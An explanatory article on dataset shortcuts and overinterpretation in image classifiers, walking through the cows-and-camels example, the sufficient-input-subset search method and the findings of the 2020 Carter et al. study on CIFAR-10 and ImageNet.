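# Dataset Shortcuts and Overinterpretation in Image Models

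## What is a dataset shortcut?

A dataset shortcut is a decision rule that works on images from the same source as an image model's training data but fails on images from elsewhere. The standard example is a model that tells cows from camels by the colour of the ground. Researchers have found shortcuts in models for everyday photographs and for hospital X-rays. Shortcuts are easy to miss because a model that uses one can still do very well on the usual test, which uses images held out of training. In a related failure called overinterpretation, a model reaches a confident answer from scattered pixels that look meaningless to a person.

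### Classifiers, confidence and test sets

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as cat, bird, deer, dog and truck (Johnson, 2022, *Image Classification*, University of Michigan lecture). Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts these numbers to reduce its errors. The trained network then computes a probability for each category and predicts the most probable one. The probability of that category is the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 99 in 100 pictures that it labels "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 show cows, but a network can compute 0.99 without being right that often.

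A large network can memorise its training pictures, so its accuracy on them proves little about how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore test the model on labelled pictures kept out of training. Usually they gather one collection, shuffle it and split it into a training set and a test set. Shuffling makes the two sets statistically alike, and such data is called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

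CIFAR-10 is one of two datasets that come up often in this field. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 chosen at random from each class, and the training set has the other 50,000, so this is strictly a same-source split.

ImageNet is much bigger and messier. Most researchers use the name for the version from an annual competition, which has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers collected candidate images from Flickr and image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one matched its class. They kept the test labels secret, so most published scores are for the validation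 set.

ImageNet's training, validation and test images only roughly share a source. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that the organisers gathered the validation and test images up to three years after the training images. In the validation set, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" pictures show one building in Buenos Aires, and all the "canoe" pictures show kayaks. Still, the organisers used the same search strategy for the earlier and later images, and habits that photographers share will show up in both.

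### Cows on grass, camels on sand

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of cows at the seaside, the top tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment by adding camels. Most people photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so a network can keep its training error low by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

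Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of cows, 95% of them on grass and the rest on sand, and 1,000 photographs of camels, 95% of them on sand and the rest on grass. A rule that uses only the background, labeling grass as cow and sand as camel, gets 950 cows and 950 camels right, an accuracy of 95%. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 950 of the cows stand on sand and 950 of the camels on grass, the same rule gets only 100 of the 2,000 photographs right. Its accuracy falls to 5%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

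Grass is a *spurious feature* for "cow" because it occurs with the class in the data but does not make anything a cow. The rule that relies on it is a *shortcut*. The change of backgrounds is a *distribution shift*, meaning a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The accuracy of the background rule equals the share of pictures in which the animal appears on the expected background, regardless of what the animal looks like.

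For the same reason, a held-out test set doesn't reveal the shortcut. A random split puts the same 95% match into both parts, so the background rule scores about 95% on both. A second rule that uses the animal's shape and errs on 5% of pictures, whatever the background, would also score 95%. The test scores would be the same, although swapping the backgrounds would sharply reduce only the background rule's accuracy. If the shape rule were right only 92% of the time, a developer who chose by test score would choose the shortcut. A larger test set from the same data would only measure the 95% more precisely.

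The test set does contain evidence of the shortcut, because the background rule misclassifies all of the 100 odd photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. But to see this, somebody has to suspect the background, label it and score those pictures separately. If every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, no breakdown of the test set would reveal the shortcut.

Arjovsky and colleagues partly blame the practice of shuffling data. Suppose green pasture appears in 80% of cow pictures from one country and 90% from another. If the two collections are kept separate, researchers can see that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place, which is a good reason to distrust it. Pooling and shuffling the pictures discards that information. Their real example is MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under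 different conditions, and the people who prepared MNIST mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets.

A 95% match is close to what researchers build into their experiments. In Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water scenes, the background matches the label in 95% of training images, according to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026). *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses an artificial cows-and-camels problem with background probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99.

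Shifts outside the laboratory are usually milder than a full swap, but they can still raise error rates substantially. Beery and colleagues also worked with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, though the mix of species was broadly the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The scenery around the animal therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since cameras and lighting also differ between sites. The increase alone doesn't show which feature is responsible, and finding out takes further work.

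### From Clever Hans to "shortcut learning"

Psychologists knew this pattern long before neural networks existed. Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trick. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number, so he appeared to do arithmetic as long as he could see someone who knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when his view was blocked.

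*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. The paper brings together cases that machine-learning researchers had described under a dozen different names, including "dataset bias", "learning under covariate shift" and the "Clever Hans effect". In one case, image models failed to recognise cows that were not on grassland. In another, a language model picked the right argument more often than chance because the word "not" happened to go with it.

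Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, so it had learned position. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position. Architecture also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

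Based on such cases, "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" adapts an old maxim of animal psychology, advising that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut is enough to explain its results. This rule concerns the burden of proof, so a given network may still really recognise cows.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

People often confuse shortcuts with other failures of image models. They differ in whether someone has tampered with the image and in which test reveals the fault.

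| Failure | Has anyone changed the pixels? | Accuracy on a same-source test | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | No | Drops below training accuracy | An ordinary held-out test |
| Adversarial example | Yes, often invisibly | Can stay high on untouched images | A search for small changes that flip the answer |
| Shortcut | No | Stays high | Data in which the usual correlation breaks |
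| Overinterpretation | No; the pixels that count keep their values | Can stay high | Finding which pixels suffice, then asking people what they see |

Held-out tests are meant to catch overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training pictures that do not recur even in new pictures from the same source. A shortcut does recur in those new pictures, so the tests do not catch it.

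Unlike a dataset shortcut, an adversarial example requires a person or procedure to alter an image until the prediction changes. But Geirhos and colleagues suggest that these tiny alterations work by modifying patterns that are highly predictive in the data and invisible to people. If so, adversarial examples are at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

Overinterpretation is the newest of the four terms. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues use it when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions of an image without features that are meaningful to people. They tested for it by blanking out most of each image and leaving the remaining pixels unchanged, and found it in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

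Overinterpretation overlaps with shortcut learning, and Carter and colleagues call the patterns they found statistical shortcuts. But whether a rule is a shortcut depends on how well it works on new data, while whether a model overinterprets depends on what people can recognise in the pixels. Grass under a cow is a shortcut that anyone can see. A faint pattern that no person can perceive might remain predictive on every new dataset, and a model that relied on it would be overinterpreting without taking a shortcut. The original paper does not separate the two concepts cleanly. It opens with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the rulers dermatologists had laid beside suspicious spots, and people can easily recognise a ruler even though it has no bearing on whether a spot is cancer.

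### When context is fair evidence

Calling grass "spurious" assumes that the task is to recognise the animal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines spurious correlations relative to a task. Some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, however strong it is. The same feature can therefore be spurious for one task and relevant to another. When the task is to sort bird photographs by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is the spurious feature.

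The same survey separates spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, as waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and on none of the others. A correlation that exists in the world often still holds once a model is in use, and a model that relies on it will be right more often. People use such correlations too. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that their judgements suffer much less than a network's when the surroundings are missing. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) counts a spurious feature as harmful when it is enough to trigger the class with no object of that class in the picture.

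Researchers do not agree on what "shortcut" means. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and sorted their reasons for objecting to a correlation, often more than one per paper. In 44% of the papers the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise to unseen data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does social or ethical harm, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers used the statistical definition, under which a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

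The choice of standard matters for overinterpretation because a pixel pattern can predict the label on every available test even though no human would use it. Such a pattern is spurious if valid features must be ones humans would use, but nobody has shown that it is spurious if valid features only have to generalise.

The intended task is fairly clear in object datasets because each label names a thing, but what counts as background still depends partly on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture labelled "tench", a kind of fish, in which an angler holds up the catch. The dataset has no class for anglers, so the person counts as background. In 2011, ImageNet's organisers added a task in which a model must also draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned what the object itself looks like rather than its surroundings. A correct box shows that a model can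 locate the fish, but not which pixels the label "tench" depended on.

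## How can one find the few pixels a model needs?

To test directly which pixels a label depends on, one can blank out part of the image and run the rest through the model again. If a model still labels a picture "tench" with high confidence after 95% of the pixels are blanked out, the remaining 5% are enough for that label. Choosing which pixels to keep is difficult because even a small image has far too many combinations to try. Carter, Mueller and colleagues proposed a simple search method in *What made you do this?* (2018), and the same four researchers adapted it to ImageNet in 2020 for their study of overinterpretation.

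### Sufficient input subsets

The search looks for a *sufficient input subset*, or SIS. Let x be an image and f(x) the model's confidence in the class it predicts for that image. For a set of pixels S, let x_S be a copy of the image in which the pixels in S keep their values and a neutral value replaces all the others. Finally, choose a confidence threshold τ (the Greek letter tau), such as 0.99. The set S is a sufficient input subset if

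f(x_S) ≥ τ

and no smaller set inside S also reaches τ.

The method also works on misclassified images, because f measures confidence in the predicted class whether or not the prediction is right. If a network labels a cat "dog" with a confidence of 0.995, the search finds pixels that are enough for the network to predict "dog". Carter and colleagues apply the search only to images that the model classifies with a confidence of at least τ before any masking, so a search with τ = 0.99 covers only the model's most confident predictions.

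The neutral value is the average over all images in the dataset. Developers usually normalise images before training by subtracting this average, so setting a pixel's three colour values to zero gives it the dataset's average colour, not black. In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with values drawn at random from the data and found that predictions changed by about the same amount. They preferred the average because it takes less computation and gives the same result every time. There is a separate dispute over whether a mostly blank image is a fair input for a network.

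Some later definitions drop the threshold and require only that the predicted class stay the same. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for example, defines "minimal sufficient pixel sets" this way. This condition is much weaker when there are 1,000 classes, because a class can come first with very little confidence. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a photograph that a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. They found a small set of pixels that kept "washbasin" in first place, but with a confidence of only 0.04.

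### Masking pixels one at a time

An image of four pixels has 16 possible subsets, so one could test them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the number of its subsets has 309 digits. Carter and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which takes the best single step each time without evaluating later steps.

The first stage is *backward selection*. Starting from the full image, the algorithm tries masking each visible pixel in turn and records the confidence. It then permanently masks the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and repeats this until the whole image is blank. The second stage restores pixels in the reverse of the order in which they were masked, until the confidence reaches τ.

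The table follows backward selection on an image with four pixels, A to D. All the confidences are invented.

| Visible pixels | Confidence | If A goes | If B goes | If C goes | If D goes | Pixel masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | C |
| A, B, D | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.93 | – | 0.70 | B |
| A, D | 0.93 | 0.30 | – | – | 0.55 | D |
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | – | – | – | A |

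Suppose τ is 0.9. The second stage restores A first, which gives a confidence of 0.55, and then D, which gives 0.93. That is above the threshold, so the algorithm returns {A, D}.

Removing C first pushed the confidence below 0.9, but removing B then raised it again. An algorithm that stopped at the first drop would have kept all four pixels, so backward selection continues until no pixels are left. In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues show a similar dip for a real image of a handwritten 9, where stopping early would have kept more pixels than necessary.

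The search uses backward selection because pixels act in combination. It always tests a pixel together with the others still visible, whereas a search that built up from a blank image would have to choose its first pixels by what each one does almost alone.

Neither A nor D can be left out of the final set, since A alone gives a confidence of 0.55 and D alone 0.30, both below τ. Likewise, no single pixel can be left out of any set that this exact version of the algorithm returns. Before the last pixel was added, the confidence was still below τ. Backward selection had chosen to remove that pixel because doing so left the confidence highest, so removing any other single pixel would also leave it below τ.

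The algorithm can also look for further sets by masking the pixels it has found and searching the rest, until the remaining pixels no longer reach τ. Suppose that B and C together give 0.94, and C alone gives 0.92. Once the algorithm masks A and D, a second search would return {C}. The first greedy search missed this smaller set because it masked C at the very start.

One can also use the ranking from backward selection to make a *pixel-subset image*, which keeps a fixed share of the pixels, those ranked highest, and sets the rest to zero. In the 2020 study, Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels for CIFAR-10, or about 51 per image, and 10% for ImageNet. All the pixel-subset images from one dataset have about the same number of visible pixels, so they can serve as training and test data. Unlike restoring pixels until the confidence reaches τ, this method doesn't ensure that each image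 reaches a given confidence.

### A faster search for ImageNet

Masking one pixel at a time is slow. The four-pixel example took 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 forward passes (runs of an image through the network), and an image with p pixels takes p(p + 1)/2. For CIFAR-10 that is 524,800 passes, which took Carter and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds per image. The ImageNet network in their main experiments takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 pixels, so one search would need about 4 billion passes. Even at the CIFAR-10 speed, that would take roughly three to five days per image.

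The faster version, *Batched Gradient SIS*, replaces most of these trials with an estimate. The mask is a grid M with one number per pixel, 0 for visible and 1 for masked. The network's input is x ⊙ (1 − M), where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The gradient of the confidence with respect to M contains one slope per pixel, which estimates how the confidence would change if that pixel began to fade out. A single backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses, gives all the slopes.

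The algorithm masks the k pixels with the highest slopes, since removing these should lower the confidence least or even raise it. It then recalculates the slopes for the remaining pixels and repeats. With k = 100, masking an ImageNet image takes 895 rounds. The second stage restores the pixels in blocks of 100, again in the reverse of the order in which they were masked, until the confidence reaches τ. This procedure found one sufficient set for each of 32 ImageNet images in one to two minutes.

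The slopes can mislead because they describe the effect of fading a pixel slightly, whereas masking removes it completely. They also describe each pixel separately. If the network needs one of two pixels but either would do, both may look safe to remove and be masked in the same block. Such errors can leave the final set larger than necessary, and the method no longer guarantees that no single pixel can be removed from it. The errors cannot make the set insufficient, because the second stage runs the actual masked image through the network and checks its confidence.

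### What a sufficient set establishes

A sufficient set has been checked for only one network, one image and one way of masking the other pixels. With a different replacement value, the same set may no longer be enough. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, tested this on sets that the SIS method had found in MNIST digits. When they replaced the other pixels with random values, 90.72% of the sets preserved the prediction, but when they set those pixels to zero, only 46.1% did.

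The set need not be the smallest one. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that finding the smallest sufficient set for a common type of neural network is NP-complete, even with a fixed replacement value. They also proved that guaranteeing a set even roughly close to the smallest size is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

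The returned set may even contain a smaller sufficient set. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) trace this weakness of greedy removal to the possibility that adding features makes a prediction less secure. Suppose the algorithm returns three pixels, and no two of them reach τ. One of the three might still reach τ alone if the algorithm masked it before the other two. The exact algorithm guarantees that removing any one pixel from its answer leaves an insufficient set, but not that removing two at once does, so its answer meets the definition of an SIS only approximately.

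An image usually has more than one sufficient set of pixels. In the 2020 study, Carter and colleagues ran both algorithms on CIFAR-10 and got sets in different parts of the image, with the gradient version favouring the edges. For one network, backward selection kept choosing pixels along the bottom border until the researchers broke ties at random, which moved the chosen pixels towards the centre. A map of sufficient pixels therefore partly reflects the search algorithm and is weak evidence about which parts of an image a network relies on.

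Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, counted sufficient sets that share no pixels. They required each set to keep the predicted class in first place with at least 90% of the original confidence. Their algorithm found two or more such sets for 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet images, nearly half. In a photograph of a tennis player that the network labelled "racket", two of the sets they found without a high confidence threshold included part of the racket. A third lay on the player's shorts and gave slightly higher confidence than either of the others. A search that returned only one set could easily have missed the shorts, or made them seem to be the only basis for the label.

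Repeating the SIS search can find more sufficient sets, but not every one, because each new set must avoid the pixels already used. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a text classifier for which "tastes" and "good" are sufficient, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing". Once the search has returned the first pair, it cannot return the second, because "tastes" has already been used.

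When a model classifies the full image, it can also rely on pixels outside the sufficient set. In the four-pixel example, A and D are sufficient, but masking them leaves B and C, which still give a confidence of 0.94, so the prediction doesn't need A and D. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if keeping only that set preserves the output, and as necessary if removing it makes the output uninformative. A set can be sufficient without being necessary if the rest of the image also contains important features.

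The rest of the image can also work against the label. In one photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was sufficient for the label "ladybug", which the network also gave the full photograph. Adding at most 20 pixels from the same photograph to this set changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Evidence for the label therefore doesn't build up steadily as pixels are added, and the network's answer on the full image depends on the combined effect of many pixels.

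This limits what the method can show about shortcuts. If a model is confident about a few pixels of sky, that proves it can reach the same confidence without the traffic light, but not that it ignores the traffic light in the full picture. Carter and colleagues' definition of overinterpretation requires only the first claim, together with evidence that people find nothing meaningful in the pixels.

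### How saliency maps differ

Saliency maps are a more familiar way to show which pixels matter. A saliency map is a picture of the input in which brighter spots mark more influential pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computes the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel and ranks pixels by the size of that slope. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, uses the grids of numbers inside a late layer of the network. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it weights each grid by its average slope, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values, which gives a coarser but less noisy map.

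Gradient maps take only one backward pass to compute. But a slope measures the effect of a small change to one pixel while the rest of the image stays fixed, which can be very different from what that pixel can do alone. Suppose a score is a + b, capped at 1, and two pixels supply a = 1 and b = 1. A small change to either pixel leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are zero and the map is dark at both pixels. Yet each pixel is sufficient, because it keeps the score at 1 without the other.

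In the 2018 paper, Carter and colleagues compared their sets from backward selection with the top features from several other ranking methods, using networks that rated beer reviews and networks that predicted where proteins bind to DNA. With the same number of features from the other rankings, the confidence was often well below the threshold, and reaching it required much larger sets.

A saliency ranking can produce a sufficient set of pixels, but only if someone restores the pixels in that order and tests the result. Kelly and Chockler did this with Grad-CAM, requiring only that the predicted class stay the same. On average, it took about 2,561 pixels (roughly 5% of the image) for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and about 30,465 (roughly 61%) for Swin-T, a newer type of network called a transformer. This difference can't be seen from the heat maps alone.

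## What did the 2020 overinterpretation study find?

Carter and colleagues used sufficient sets and pixel-subset images to test whether networks with high test scores need anything in a picture that a person would recognise. They released the study as a preprint in March 2020 and presented a revised version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 could classify test pictures about as accurately from 5% of the pixels as from the whole picture, while four people given the same task mostly failed. On ImageNet, the result was similar for one network and much weaker for another.

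For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained three kinds of convolutional network: ResNet20 (0.27 million parameters), ResNet18 (11.2 million) and VGG16 (14.7 million). They trained five copies of each, which differed only in their random starting values. For ImageNet, they used Inception v3 and ResNet50 networks that others had already trained.

### About 25 pixels are enough on CIFAR-10

The first experiment measured how few pixels a network needs to classify an image with a confidence of at least 0.99. ResNet18 reached that confidence on 8,596 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each of these, Carter and colleagues searched for a sufficient set of pixels at the same threshold. The sets averaged 2.53% of the image for ResNet18, 2.36% for ResNet20 and 2.18% for VGG16. That is 22 to 26 scattered pixels out of 1,024.

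The sets might be this small because the networks are overconfident and reach 0.99 too easily. To test this, the researchers recalibrated one network of each kind with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For ResNet18, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and the average sufficient set grew to 3.54% of the image, or about 36 pixels. ResNet20's sets grew to 2.94%. Overconfidence therefore explains part, but not most, of why these two networks' sets are so small. VGG16 is harder to judge because, although its sets grew to 8.26%, only 23 images still reached a confidence of 0.99 after recalibration, down from 9,048.

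The second experiment fixed the number of pixels instead of the confidence. The researchers kept only the 5% of pixels that a network ranked highest in each test image, about 51 pixels, and had the same network classify the result. ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images. Average confidence was higher on the reduced images than on the full ones, by 3.5 percentage points for ResNet20, 1.6 for ResNet18 and 1.2 for VGG16. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overinterpretation.

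The extra confidence is less surprising because the search favours pixels that support the predicted class, right or wrong, and discards those that count against it. If the search preserved every prediction, accuracy on the subsets would equal accuracy on full images. The 94.8% therefore means that the search can almost always find 51 pixels that preserve the network's prediction, which is striking but isn't independent evidence that those pixels identify the object.

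Other networks classified the same pixel subsets poorly. When the researchers ran one ResNet18's subsets through a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 scored 27.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. All these networks do well on full images, so Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns a network could use, and that the training data do not determine which ones it will learn.

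They also tested a network that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. During training, an algorithm changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 to try to fool the network, which had to keep giving the right answer. Earlier work had suggested that such networks rely on features that make more sense to people, but this one also assigned confidences of at least 0.99 to sparse sets of pixels that looked meaningless. This evidence comes from a handful of example images, which show that adversarial training doesn't prevent overinterpretation but can't establish whether it reduces the problem.

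### Training new networks on the remaining pixels

A sufficient set might only reflect a quirk of the network it came from. To test this, Carter and colleagues made pixel-subset versions of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, using one trained network of each kind to rank the pixels. They then trained new networks on the 50,000 training subsets, with the true labels, and tested them on the 10,000 test subsets, so the new networks never saw a complete image.

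New ResNet18 networks trained and tested on the sparse pixels reached 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as ResNet18 networks trained and tested on full images. Networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels got only about half of the images right. The researchers see these results as the main evidence that the sparse pixels carry real information about the classes. A pattern that occurred in the training subsets but not in the test subsets would not have helped the new networks.

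The kind of network trained on the pixels made little difference to accuracy, which depended more on which network had selected them. ResNet20 and VGG16 networks both reached 94.88% when trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18. ResNet18 and VGG16 networks reached only about 92.5% when trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20, and the results for pixels selected by a VGG16 were similar.

However, the ResNet18 networks trained on the subsets classified only 20.9% of full test images correctly, and the VGG16 networks 41.6%. Carter and colleagues point out that full images are very different from the subsets these networks were trained on, and that the networks may rely on different features from those used by a network trained on full images. The retraining experiment is therefore evidence about what information the subsets contain, but it can't show that the original ResNet18 uses that information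 when it classifies a full image.

### Plates, bamboo and sky in ImageNet

On ImageNet, the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.9 and used the faster, gradient-based search. Inception v3 classified 23,080 of the 50,000 validation images with at least that much confidence. On average, 9.1% of an image's pixels were enough to keep the model's confidence at or above the threshold. That is a larger share than on CIFAR-10, and because ImageNet images are much bigger, it comes to more than 8,000 pixels.

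The average share of the image that Inception v3 needed varied widely by class, and for some classes it was far above the overall average. The smallest was 1.1%, for "bearskin", the tall fur hat that some guards wear, followed by "bath towel" at 1.3% and "wallet" at 1.4%. At the other end, "English foxhound" needed 40.0%, and two other dog breeds, the Japanese spaniel and the whippet, needed about 27% each. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so a network may need more pixels to classify one of them with high confidence than to classify a hat.

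Several of the example images became well known. In a photograph labelled "pizza", the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the surrounding table, not on the pizza. They included bamboo in an image of a giant panda, and they were pixels of sky for a traffic light and a street sign. One example from a transformer network looked similar.

The bamboo and the plate do not quite fit the researchers' definition of overinterpretation, because people can see why bamboo goes with pandas and round plates with pizza. If the network relies on them, they are familiar spurious features, like grass in photos of cows. The sky is a better example, because a patch of sky gives a person no reason to choose "traffic light" over hundreds of other outdoor classes.

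A news article from the researchers' university, MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, claims more than the experiment supports. It says the network classified traffic lights and street signs from backgrounds, edges or patterns of sky "irrespective of what else was in the image". Even if sky pixels alone are enough for the network to classify an image, the traffic light may also have influenced the answer when it was visible.

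Across the validation images, the sufficient pixels were concentrated near the borders, although photographers usually put the object near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. They also found that the gradient-based search often masked the most prominent parts of a picture first. But the same search favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, so the search itself may cause some of the concentration at the borders.

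The researchers then repeated the accuracy tests with the top 10% of pixels, and also with larger shares for the two original networks. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's first choice is the right label.

| Images used | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| The network's own top 20% of pixels | 76.8% | 68.4% |
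| The network's own top 15% of pixels | 76.2% | 61.1% |
| The network's own top 10% of pixels | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| New networks trained and tested on the top 10% | 71.4% | 65.7% |

Inception v3 lost little accuracy when given only 10% of each image's pixels. ResNet50 lost 31 percentage points, and with 20% of the pixels it was still about 8 points below its accuracy on full images. The experiment doesn't show whether ResNet50 needs more of the image or whether the approximate search works less well on it and misses better sets of pixels.

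Retraining recovered much of the accuracy ResNet50 had lost, but the new networks still scored more than 10 points below the full-image score. The paper describes the overall drop in accuracy as small or minimal. That is fair for CIFAR-10 and roughly fair for Inception v3, but it understates the drop for ResNet50.

Inception v3's top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five most probable, also fell, from 93.5% on full images to 83.4% on its own 10% subsets. This is probably because the search preserves only the network's first choice. When that choice is wrong, the search keeps pixels that support the wrong class, and the right one can drop out of the top five.

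### What people saw in the same pixels

Small sets of pixels are evidence of overinterpretation only if people can't recognise anything in them. Carter and colleagues tested this with four volunteers and 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks had classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99. They made three masked versions of each image, keeping the top 5%, 30% or 50% of pixels as ranked by backward selection. Each volunteer assigned each of the 300 masked images to one of the ten classes, starting with the versions that kept the fewest pixels.

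| Share of pixels visible | Correct answers, average of four people |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

With 5% of the pixels, the volunteers did slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing, but far worse than the networks. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped the volunteers. Blue pixels near the top of an image may be sky, for example, which makes an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

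For comparison, the researchers cite a human accuracy of about 94% on full CIFAR-10 images. That figure comes from one person, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who classified 400 images and described the exercise in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). He recognised some images from distinct parts, such as a cat's ears, and others purely from context and overall cues such as colour. The volunteers may have beaten chance by using context and overall cues too.

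Four people are a small sample, but the gap between their 19% and the networks' 95% is too wide for that to matter much. A more serious weakness is that the volunteers got no training images, while the retrained networks had been trained on 50,000 sparse ones. Some training might have raised the human scores, though probably not to anywhere near 95%. The original networks had not been trained on sparse images either, but the search had picked pixels specifically to suit them.

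The volunteers also saw every picture three times, with more pixels each time, so earlier views may have raised their later scores somewhat. This would not affect the 5% score, which matters most. The researchers ran no such test on ImageNet, so their statement that people cannot make out the 10% subsets of ImageNet images rests on how the examples look.

### Smaller sets on misclassified images

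Carter and colleagues tested whether overinterpretation is related to errors by comparing the sufficient sets of correctly and incorrectly classified images. At every confidence threshold they used, the sets were smaller on average for the misclassified images. The same was true for a sample of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with added noise, blur and other damage.

The pixel sets were smaller for misclassified images, even though the networks were less confident on those images and fewer pixels should have been removable before confidence dropped below the threshold. The researchers conclude that lower confidence cannot explain the smaller sets, and that errors often rest on smaller and more spurious patterns. Set size also varies with the predicted class, so if errors are more common in some classes than in others, that could account for part of the difference.

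Carter and colleagues also report that more accurate models tend to have larger sufficient sets. They enlarged the sets by averaging several networks and by hiding random pixels during training, two methods for reducing overinterpretation. However, VGG16 had slightly smaller sufficient sets than ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, even though it was more accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set (86.2% to 84.0%).

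The link between small sufficient sets and errors is not a general rule, so a small set is not a reliable warning that a prediction is wrong. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used a different search and no confidence threshold, and found larger sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones in all 15 ImageNet networks it studied. For Inception v3, the sets averaged 27.1% of the image for wrong answers and 23.1% for right ones.

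### A claim about networks and a claim about data

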